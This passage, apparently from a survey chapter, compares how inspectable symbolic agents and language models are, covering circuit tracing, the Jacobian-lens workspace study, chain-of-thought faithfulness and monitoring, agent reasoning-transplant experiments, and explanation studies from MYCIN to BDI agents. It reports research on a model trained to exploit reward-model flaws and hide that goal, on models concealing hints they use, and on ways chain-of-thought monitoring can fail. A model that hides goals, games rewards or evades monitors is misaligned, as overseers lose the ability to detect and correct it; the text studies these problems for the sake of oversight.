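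Findings like this support looking inside a network without deciding in advance what to look for. Take the end-to-end travel assistant that booked the £38 train only because it came first in the list. An engineer who suspected this could shuffle the timetable and see whether the booking changed, without looking inside the network. But she would have to think of testing list position. A graph might show her a strong path from features for "first item" and a weak one from features for price, even if she had been wondering about something else.

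### How often the method succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot a key mechanism in under ten minutes and see the overall picture in an hour or two, though follow-up tests take additional time.

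One source of failure is that the copy does not always behave like the original model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with features and left out the corrections for error. On prompts that the model answered correctly but without great confidence, the copy chose the same next token half the time. They also disturbed the original and a copy that included the corrections in the same way. The two reacted similarly one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A long chain of steps in a graph is therefore less trustworthy than a single step.

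Another gap is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in French, one important influence worked by changing where the model attended, which the graph could not represent.

These gaps matter most when someone wants to show that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant chance that their method would miss the important computation, so finding no problem should reassure people only slightly. An engineer who searches all of a Soar program's rules and finds none that fires a weapon has learned much more.

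### A workspace that developed in training

A newer method is faster and covers more, but in less detail. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model has anything like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. According to that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a few of their results enter a shared store that other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the circuits that adjust a reader's posture, which work unnoticed, with a plan for where to shop, which the reader can describe and reason about.

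Gurnee and colleagues began with the ability to describe. They looked for internal representations that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. If h is the vector at some intermediate layer, a small change in h changes the vectors at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. The researchers measured this effect across a thousand prompts and averaged it to get a matrix J for each layer. They then computed

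scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own table for turning a final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into proportions. The highest scores give a short list of words that h tends to make the model say. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to mention spiders, for example, from whatever a spider happens to be doing in one sentence. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

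In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, the J-space had meaningful contents only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Around 25 words were active there at once, and they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the larger Claude Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry on the list was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is close to a trace of the calculation, although nobody had programmed the model to keep one.

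Interventions showed that these words affect the model's reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the J-space but not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model could also use one stored concept for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across a wider set of such tests, however, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength.

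The lens also confirmed the finding about rhymes. Sonnet had planned to end a line with "coming fight", but when the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the J-space, it wrote "morning light". Because the lens works differently from the features in the 2025 study, the planning is less likely to have been an artefact of those features.

To find out what the J-space is for, the researchers removed its ten most active words at each token. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In a related test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still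 continued the passage in Spanish. The J-space therefore seems to matter for reporting and flexible reasoning, while more routine processing bypasses it.

### Finding a hidden goal

Both methods have also helped researchers find a goal that a model had learned to conceal. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning this when asked. Using circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one when the dialogue format was removed. The model also tended to add a verse about its own poem, and suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

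Using the Jacobian lens, researchers found "reward" and "bias" in a model of the same kind even when it was asked "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. A conversation alone would probably not have revealed the goal, since the model had learned not to disclose it. But in both studies, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice the two words among others such as "chat" and "assistant" and guess why they were there.

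### What the finding means for designers

The J-space is already present in the base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that learning systems develop this kind of organisation under the right computational pressures. If so, developers may get one of the main components of a cognitive architecture without building it, and can read some of its contents without having designed the network to be readable.

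Advocates of designed architectures can also take encouragement from the result. A network that nobody designed to have a working memory has developed something that plays a role similar to working memory in the Common Model of Cognition. This evidence is more independent than the agreement between related architectures such as Soar and Sigma. It isn't fully independent, because language models learn from human-written text and the researchers were looking for properties taken from a theory of the human brain.

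A designed working memory still gives an observer guarantees that the J-space doesn't. Soar acts only on choices recorded in its working memory, and even its well-practised reactions are rules that an engineer can read. Claude can act on information that never enters the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, although no character count appeared in the J-space and swapping the counts there made no difference. A person reading only the J-space would have found no reason for the line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might escape notice in the same way, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to keep a model safe.

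The J-space is also a poorer record than a good Soar trace. It might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related, whereas Soar's working memory stores relations explicitly. The lens can show a concept as a unit only if the model's vocabulary has a single token for it, so "prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in a document, appears as two separate words. The researchers can't interpret some readouts and don't know whether these are noise or meaningful content they have failed to recognise.

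Most of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited responses from outside experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that Anthropic's report was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly because of their questions. Their scrutiny of the comparison with the brain is useful, but it is no substitute for repeating the experiments. Outsiders can try the lens on models whose weights are public, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on one of them.

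### Reasoning written out in words

A model's chain of thought is a second source of transparency, and people can read it without special tools. Its defenders point out that it often contains what people want from a trace: the goal, the options, the reasons for rejecting some of them and the point where the model revised its conclusion. Unlike a Soar agent's trace, it doesn't need a programmer to provide a vocabulary in advance.

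In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues made the safety case for chains of thought, arguing that a person or another program could read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They expected such signs because models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, and must do so on sufficiently hard tasks. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many steps in a row before it must produce a token. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On such tasks the text is part of the reasoning, because it serves as working memory.

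The workspace experiments offer some support for this. Removing the J-space reduced a model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the written working held information the model would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

The researchers also tested whether changing what a model would say changes how it acts. They added a question to unfinished tasks asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it to answer with honest and ethical reflections. They then gave it new tasks without that question. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after an earlier agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in its J-space. Suppressing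 those and related words raised the score to 0.22. In this case, at least, the concepts the model had learned to express also guided its behaviour when it wasn't expressing them.

Neither result shows that a given chain of thought is complete. A model can reason briefly within its layers and write something else, and researchers have to measure how often that happens. The defenders themselves call the opportunity fragile. Developers could lose it by rewarding models for reasoning that looks acceptable to a reader, or by building models that reason in vectors instead of words.

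## Does the visible record show what caused the action?

An agent's record can be complete and easy to read without having affected what the agent did. A direct way to check is to change one entry, run the agent again from that point and see whether its action changes accordingly. If a robot takes the long way round and its record contains "the door is locked", replacing that entry with "the door is open" should send it through the door.

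*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing language agents, expresses the test as a formula. Let q be the request and s₁, …, sₙ the steps of the agent's written reasoning. The answer is

a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

where f is the model. An auditor replaces step k with a step s′ₖ that contradicts it, lets the agent write the later steps again and gets

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

If a* is the same as a, step k probably made no difference, although a later step may have made up for its loss. As with the Explore-Execute Chain, the model receives the request as well as the written steps, so it can answer without using the steps.

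Editing the record can test only the entries it contains. To find a cause that the record omits, researchers have to change something outside it, such as the order of a list or a remark in the prompt, and check whether the action changes without that cause appearing in the record. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Editing one belief in a rule-based agent

The symbolic travel assistant booked the £38 train rather than the £70 one. If a tester pauses it after it has stored the journeys in working memory but before the fare rule fires, and changes £38 to £88, the assistant will book the £70 train. If the tester changes £38 to £45 instead, the assistant will still book the first train because it is cheaper. Anyone who has read the fare rule can predict both results.

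This works because the fare rule reads only working memory, not the timetable or the user's message. The choice depends on the rules and the contents of working memory, so the request can affect it only by changing those contents. Because the architecture is designed this way, an experiment would mainly test whether the programmers had built it correctly. In ACT-R, noise complicates this a little, since an edit may change only the probability of each choice. Johnson's Debrief relied on the same property of Soar when it removed facts from a simulated pilot's memory to identify which ones had affected its decision.

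The tester has to edit the right entry at the right moment. If a BDI robot looks in the fridge after the edit, it will replace the edited belief about beer with what it sees. In Soar, changing "the jug is empty" without changing the amount of water would leave the agent with two conflicting entries.

Editing also exposes entries that don't affect the agent's actions, such as a "reason: safety" label that a Soar program adds automatically. Changing the label to "reason: speed" would have no effect, because no rule reads it. A tester can't always edit the preferences that an explainer infers for a BDI agent, because the agent may not store them.

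Even a successful edit does not explain where the belief came from. If a neural network read the fare from a photograph, the edit shows that the assistant acted on the number 38, but not why the network output 38. An edit also does not show why the language model inferred a ban on changing trains from a heavy suitcase.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Some of the best-known tests of chains of thought change something outside the written reasoning. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the model's answers but didn't appear in its chains of thought. This rules out a simple picture in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. A rule-based agent does fit that picture, with working memory in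 place of the written reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, disclose the hints they use. A fair score for such a test counts only the cases in which the hint made a difference. For example, if adding a hint to the prompt makes a model switch to the hinted answer on 100 questions, and the model mentions the hint on 15 of them, it scores 15%. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models that Chen and colleagues tested revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases.

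Such a low score is strong evidence that the text omits causes. It doesn't show that the rest of the text had no effect, since a model might use a hint and also rely on some of the arithmetic it wrote.

Other measurements vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Another study it cites found that a standard kind of training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. This makes sense, because such training doesn't reward a model for writing down everything that led to its answer. Percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable, since each depends on the hints, the tasks and the definition of faithfulness.

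*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) argues that the problem also occurs without planted hints. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed nonetheless treated chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems, where a wrong explanation could have serious consequences.

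### When the task needs the writing

The most important reply is that a model doesn't need to write anything to use a simple hint such as "the answer is C", because it can process the hint within its layers. Emmons and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks, and Dhoot repeated their test on 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but they did so at close to the baseline rate when using the hint required computation. Such a hint might give the answer only as the result of a long calculation, which is hard to do without writing.

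*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) takes a similar view. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. It recommends treating the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a full account of the model's reasoning. This claim is weaker than the one advocates make for a Soar trace, but it's enough for some purposes. For example, a monitor looking for a complicated attack needs the text to include the steps of the attack, but not a bias that affected the choice of words.

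This defence depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that changes as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. The news site Gizmodo called the result "not reassuring".

### Giving an agent someone else's reasoning

Builders of language agents want the agent's explicit beliefs, memories and plans to control what it does, which requires more than a chain of thought that is often informative. Several experiments from 2026 test for this control by altering the text and checking whether the agent's next action changes.

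Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, archive files. The agent had to move every unlocked log file and leave the locked ones alone. Its prompt contained the full history of commands and observations. In one experiment, the researchers made two versions of each history that differed only in whether a particular file was locked. They had the model write its reasoning for each version, then swapped the reasoning between the two.

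Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning from the version in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. Results for the other model were similar. The agent acted on the reasoning even though the prompt still contained the evidence that the file was locked.

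When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock and left the rest of the model's reasoning intact, the decision changed in just one pair. In a Soar agent whose rules used that belief, changing "locked" to "unlocked" would be enough to change the decision. The language model seems to have followed the conclusion and plan in the text, even when they no longer agreed with the stated belief about the lock. An observer who reads "the file is unlocked, so I'll move it" can't assume that the second half depends on the first.

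Swapping the reasoning had less effect when the agent had to keep track of a change. In another set of histories, a background program switched the file's lock once without announcing the new value. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both are small models from one developer, so the results don't establish how larger agents behave.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar transplant on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid that it could see in full. The researchers combined the description of one situation with part of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had made a different move, and then forced it to choose a move. On average, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the move associated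 with the transplanted reasoning, and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made in the situation described.

Adding a single sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct could have the same effect. The agent always switched when it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. These results show that the text can control the action. But an inserted claim about the right move resembles an outside instruction, so the agent's response to it doesn't prove that the agent's own sentences had been steering it.

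Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent at many points in its reasoning and asked for a move each time, to find out when it decided. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The text explicitly stated the choice in 753 decisions, and in nearly all of them the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens before the statement. The statement is therefore a poor guide to when the agent decided, and much of the text after the preference settled may be commentary.

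Changes in the agent's stated beliefs explained few of the changes in its preferred move. The researchers asked the agent about six facts, such as whether it held the key, and checked whether its answers switched between right and wrong when it changed its preferred move. They did in only 14 of 682 changes. The agent already answered most of these questions correctly, and it may have been revising its route rather than its view of the grid. But in three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. A symbolic agent with the same belief and a rule against moving into walls would not have done this.

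### Correct memories and old notes

Mouseli and Moayedi tested a version of an obvious remedy, giving a language model a reliable working memory. They placed an accurate table of every file's location and lock immediately before the command. Without the table or any reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. The table reduced this to 32%, and the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. With the table, the model still often moved files listed as locked. It also made more attempts, so the total number of violations didn't fall.

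For designers of hybrid agents, this is the most troubling result in the study. An engineer who looked in the agent's memory would find the right facts and reasonably expect the right action. Soar connects facts to actions through rules that people can inspect, but in this agent the connection is inside the model, and storing better facts doesn't fix it.

Notes from earlier steps were among the causes of the agent's actions, and it sometimes acted on them even after a later event had made them out of date. At 75 points where Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, the researchers added an event that locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its old notes in place and in 10 with them removed. When it had the notes and also reasoned afresh, it moved the file in 21 cases. A BDI agent could make the same mistake if its programmer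 forgot to write a rule for updating the belief, but an engineer could find that omission in the program.

### Plans that the agent might have followed anyway

The effect of a stated plan is harder to test because an agent may do what the plan requires for some other reason. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. Its standard instructions contain a four-part plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers removed the plan, cut parts from it, added to it, changed its order or repeated it during the run.

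Without any plan, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through most of the standard sequence. GPT-5 mini followed part of it. When the researchers supplied a plan without the reproduction phase, both models often reproduced the bug anyway. One of the study's measures, plan phase fidelity, captures this:

fidelity = number of planned phases ÷ number of phases planned or performed

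An agent that carried out a three-phase plan and added one phase of its own would score 0.75. On the bugs it fixed under the shortened plan, Devstral-small carried out all the planned phases but averaged 0.53, so it usually added several. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, it still reproduced the bug first.

The experiment shows that training had already taught Devstral-small much of the routine in the standard plan. A person who saw the plan and watched the model follow it would naturally attribute the behaviour to the plan. The researchers could separate the two causes only by changing the plan.

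The plan had some influence. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, and repeating it every five steps improved their success. When the plan put patching first, DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new order. However, a drop in success after an edit doesn't always mean that the agent had been using the missing part of the plan. When the reproduction phase was absent, DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed commands in 349 runs, which suggests that the altered prompt had disrupted it more generally.

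Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for a plan's influence inside the model. They asked an agent for a plan near the start of a household task, then created two histories with the same actions and observations, one with the request and plan and one without. Before each action, they compared the internal vectors h₁ and h₂ that the two histories produced:

contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

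For Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, so the plan's presence made much less difference to the model's internal state after a single step. This doesn't prove that the model forgot the plan, because the histories differed in length and the agent's later thoughts could bring parts of the plan back into the shorter history. In an exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time.

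Mehta and Datta also tried deleting old messages to save space. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and in 22.0% when it kept only its basic instructions and four recent messages. When it also kept the plan, it succeeded in 20.7%. They had no task-level data to estimate the uncertainty, but the plan alone clearly didn't make up for the missing history.

In these experiments the plan was only advice, and the model could ignore it. A hybrid agent can have a stronger link between plan and action if the surrounding program enforces the plan, for example by refusing a patch until the agent has run a test that fails. An engineer could then rely on the order of those two steps, although the reason for the particular patch would still be hidden inside the model.

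### People also misreport their reasons

People, like language models, sometimes give plausible reasons that had little to do with why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. The end-to-end travel assistant made the same kind of mistake when it picked the first train and reported that it had compared prices.

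In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers later, such as "ocean-moon", which might lead someone to name Tide as a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

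Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain themselves by using general theories about what causes what, instead of observing their own thinking. Their best evidence comes from a study in which people read a sad passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but comparison with the other readers showed no detectable effect. When asked to guess the description's influence, the other readers predicted almost the same effect that the first group had reported. If people can give the same explanation without having had the experience, the explanation probably doesn't depend on privileged access to that experience.

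Later results are more encouraging. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 between the weight people said they gave each feature of an option and the weight that best fitted their choices. Between a third and a half of people correctly reported their whole method of choosing, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Nisbett and Wilson had also deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, though the two researchers were poor at predicting which influences would matter.

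The stockings experiment has other interpretations. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that position may have made one pair look brighter to some shoppers, who then reported their reason accurately but were wrong about the stockings. Others may have thought they were being asked to justify the choice and never tried to identify its cause.

People also report what they think more reliably than why they think it. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans well. A shopper can know that she prefers the stockings on the right, and that she intends to buy them, without knowing what caused the preference.

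People use the vocabulary of beliefs, desires and valuings for false explanations as well as true ones, so a BDI agent's explanation in those terms may not show what caused its action. An engineer can at least edit one of the agent's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. A language model that has learned from human explanations may give a reason that people would find plausible instead of the real one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, when it had actually used a different method.

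The designs differ in how confidently an observer can predict the effect of changing the record:

| Design | What it records | How strongly the record is tied to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Soar with symbolic preferences | Beliefs, options, preferences and the selected operator | Strongly, because the rules that act read the same entries |
| ACT-R | Buffer contents, matching rules and utilities | Strongly, although noise can change which matching rule fires |
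| BDI agent | Beliefs, goals, available plans and the chosen plan | Strongly for beliefs and goals, but weakly for preferences that an explainer infers later |
| Language model with separate checkers | Requirements, proposals and verdicts | Strongly for verdicts, but not for what the model proposes |
| Language agent with notes or a plan in its prompt | Notes, plan, observations and actions | Partly: old notes can mislead the agent, and trained habits can override the plan |
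| Language model with a chain of thought | Written reasoning | More strongly when the task requires written working than when the model can answer without it |
| End-to-end network studied by circuit tracing | Internal numbers and a graph of selected features | Unknown until researchers test the links in the graph |

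## Do the explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can be faithful without improving a person's understanding. Builders of medical advice programs discovered this in the 1970s, long before anyone ran experiments on BDI agents. One such program, Stanford University's MYCIN, used medical knowledge written as if-then rules to help doctors choose antibiotics. Its builders wanted it to explain itself partly so that people would use it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

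When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. A doctor who typed WHY three times learned that the answer would help determine whether the patient's immune system was suppressed, then whether the patient was taking steroids, and finally which organisms were causing the meningitis. These replies explained well how one goal led to another.

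### A rule without its reason

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes what happened when he tried to teach medical students with these rules. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. His best-known example is a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline. For a six-year-old patient, a trace would contain something like this:

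```
rule        if the patient is under 8, don't prescribe tetracycline
fact        the patient is 6
conclusion  don't prescribe tetracycline
```

The medical grounds for the rule are a chain of causes that appears nowhere in the program:

```
a young child takes tetracycline
  -> the drug builds up in growing bone
  -> the permanent teeth turn dark
  -> this is an undesirable change to the body
  -> so don't give the drug
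```

Like students, Clancey had once found the rule puzzling. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls writing an essay about it in 1975 because he knew what all its words meant but couldn't see why it was correct.

The missing steps matter most when a case is unusual. Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work. A doctor who knows that the harm is dark teeth can decide to accept it, but one who has only the rule can't weigh it against the infection and can only obey or ignore it. The Army training game had the same gap, because it could list the steps of an assault but not the reason for their order.

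Adding every missing step wouldn't solve the problem, because a causal explanation can always be extended. The tetracycline chain soon leads to chemical bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already know. Most people accept that the drug discolours teeth without asking how, and nobody needs to be told why discoloured teeth are unwelcome. How much to explain therefore depends on the listener. Wall (1981) notes that Clancey gave his tutoring program rules about teaching and a four-level measure of the student's knowledge, from beginner to expert.

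An explanation can help even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but Clancey says it still works as a memory aid. It would rate highly if we judged it by whether students remember the rule.

### Storing the reasons

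Swartout found a similar gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself (*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, 1981).

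Some users asked how the program calculated a figure, which its existing explanations covered. Others weren't sure what a term meant. One wondered whether a patient's kidney function counted as "stable" if it was steadily abnormal. Others asked for justification. When one user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout gave an answer the program couldn't have given: the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

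The program's explanations came straight from its code. If a patient's calcium was above 10, for example, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons for reducing the dose. A doctor reading this would see some of the program's record-keeping but not the medical reason for the reduction. Digitalis and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and the combination can be dangerous. The code runs without this fact, although the programmer needed it to write the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

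His solution, XPLAIN, has one program write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so:

1. People supply facts about the field, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and general principles for treating patients.
2. An automatic programmer starts from an abstract goal and uses the facts and principles to break it down into detailed code.
3. It stores the path from each goal to the code that carries it out.
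4. When a doctor asks for a justification, a text generator finds the current step in that record and retrieves the grounds for it.

XPLAIN uses the same facts to write the code and to justify it. If a programmer had instead typed "high calcium increases the risk" beside the relevant line, anyone who later changed the line might have forgotten to change the sentence. XPLAIN's justifications are only as good as the facts and principles that people supply. The 1979 trials show that users wanted reasons of this kind, but the trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze them, so they don't show that the reasons improved anyone's decisions.

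BDI programmers face the same choice. The inspection robot that prioritized barrels over walls could report that priority, but nobody had stored the reason for it. By 1993 Clancey had come to see such reasons as design notes that should record what was wrong with the previous version, rather than as permanent proof that a rule is correct.

### Which explanations people like

Most experiments on BDI explanations have asked people which ones they prefer. To help trainees understand the virtual characters in a training exercise, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) generated four types of explanation from the characters' beliefs and goals and asked 20 people which they considered most useful. The sample was small, and a trainee's opinion of an explanation doesn't measure how much the trainee learned from it.

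The same year, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (Broekens, Harbers and colleagues) studied an agent that makes pancakes. Thirty people rated how natural its explanations sounded and how useful they would be for learning to cook. The best type of explanation depended on the action, so a system that always uses one format will not always give the best explanation. Preferences also varied with the listener's age in *Personalised self-explanation by robots* (Kaptein and colleagues, 2017), in which a robot explained its actions by its goals or by its beliefs. Adults preferred the goal-based explanations more strongly than children did.

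These early studies didn't test valuings (stated preferences). Winikoff and colleagues tested them with the example of the visitor who wants coffee. They recruited 109 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, split them into three groups that each saw the visitor get coffee from a different place, and had each person rank five explanations. People favoured a combination of a valuing with beliefs, and a concrete valuing such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Both did better than the pattern Harbers had proposed, which gives a goal and the belief that made the action possible. A vague valuing, that this was the best possible coffee available, came last in every group except the one that saw the visitor go to the shop, where the coffee really was the best.

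*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a later survey that separated the parts of an explanation more carefully. Participants were asked to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home, although they usually walk or cycle. The assistant could explain the purchase with beliefs (no bicycle was available), a valuing (the bus was faster than walking, and speed mattered most to the user), a desire (to let the user catch the bus) and a link (it had to buy a ticket so that the user could travel). Participants ranked five combinations of these.

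Including a valuing raised the odds that people would prefer an explanation by 1,002%. Beliefs raised them by 127% and desires by 72%, while links lowered them by 69%. An increase of 1,002% means multiplying the odds by about 11, so the four multipliers are 11.02, 2.27, 1.72 and 0.31. In the kind of model the researchers used, each explanation has a weight w, and the chance that a person ranks explanation i first is

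P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

For second place, the same formula applies to the remaining explanations, and so on for later places. If the effects multiply, the published odds imply the following percentages, which are calculated from the model and are not counts of people.

| Contents of the explanation | Weight | Implied chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | 25.0 | 45% |
| Valuing, beliefs, desire and link | 13.5 | 24% |
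| Valuing | 11.0 | 20% |
| Beliefs and desire | 3.9 | 7% |
| Beliefs | 2.3 | 4% |

The figure for links is the least reliable. Only one explanation contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length. Harbers and colleagues had also found that people rarely chose links, but Winikoff and Sidorenko still advise against dropping them without further tests. Their results are evidence against the older practice of giving a single belief or goal, since the favourite explanation wasn't the shortest.

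The participants came from lectures at a New Zealand business school, emails to students and social media. The published analysis of trust covers 74 of them. None of them had used the assistant. The large effect of valuings also makes things difficult for designers, because an explainer often has to infer valuings afterwards.

### When a full explanation did worse than none

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* is the most informative of these experiments because one group received no explanations. Winikoff wanted to know whether shorter answers to contrastive questions would help people more than the full list of factors. His filter removed most of the coffee explanation, but it removed less in two example programs from a planning competition, an elevator controller and a delivery system. In those programs, contrastive answers generally kept between 50% and 85% of the factors.

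For the human study, Winikoff recruited 161 people online. He excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. The remaining 104 were split into three groups of about 35, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, they rated their trust in the system and judged whether it had done what it should. Those who had received explanations also rated the quality of the explanations. At the end, all 104 saw the full and contrastive versions side by side and chose between them.

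| What the system did | Contrastive answer | Version people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | The ingredients were all at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It wasn't yet at the station | Full |
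| Drone gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and holding supplies not yet delivered | No clear preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and wasn't at the depot | No clear preference |

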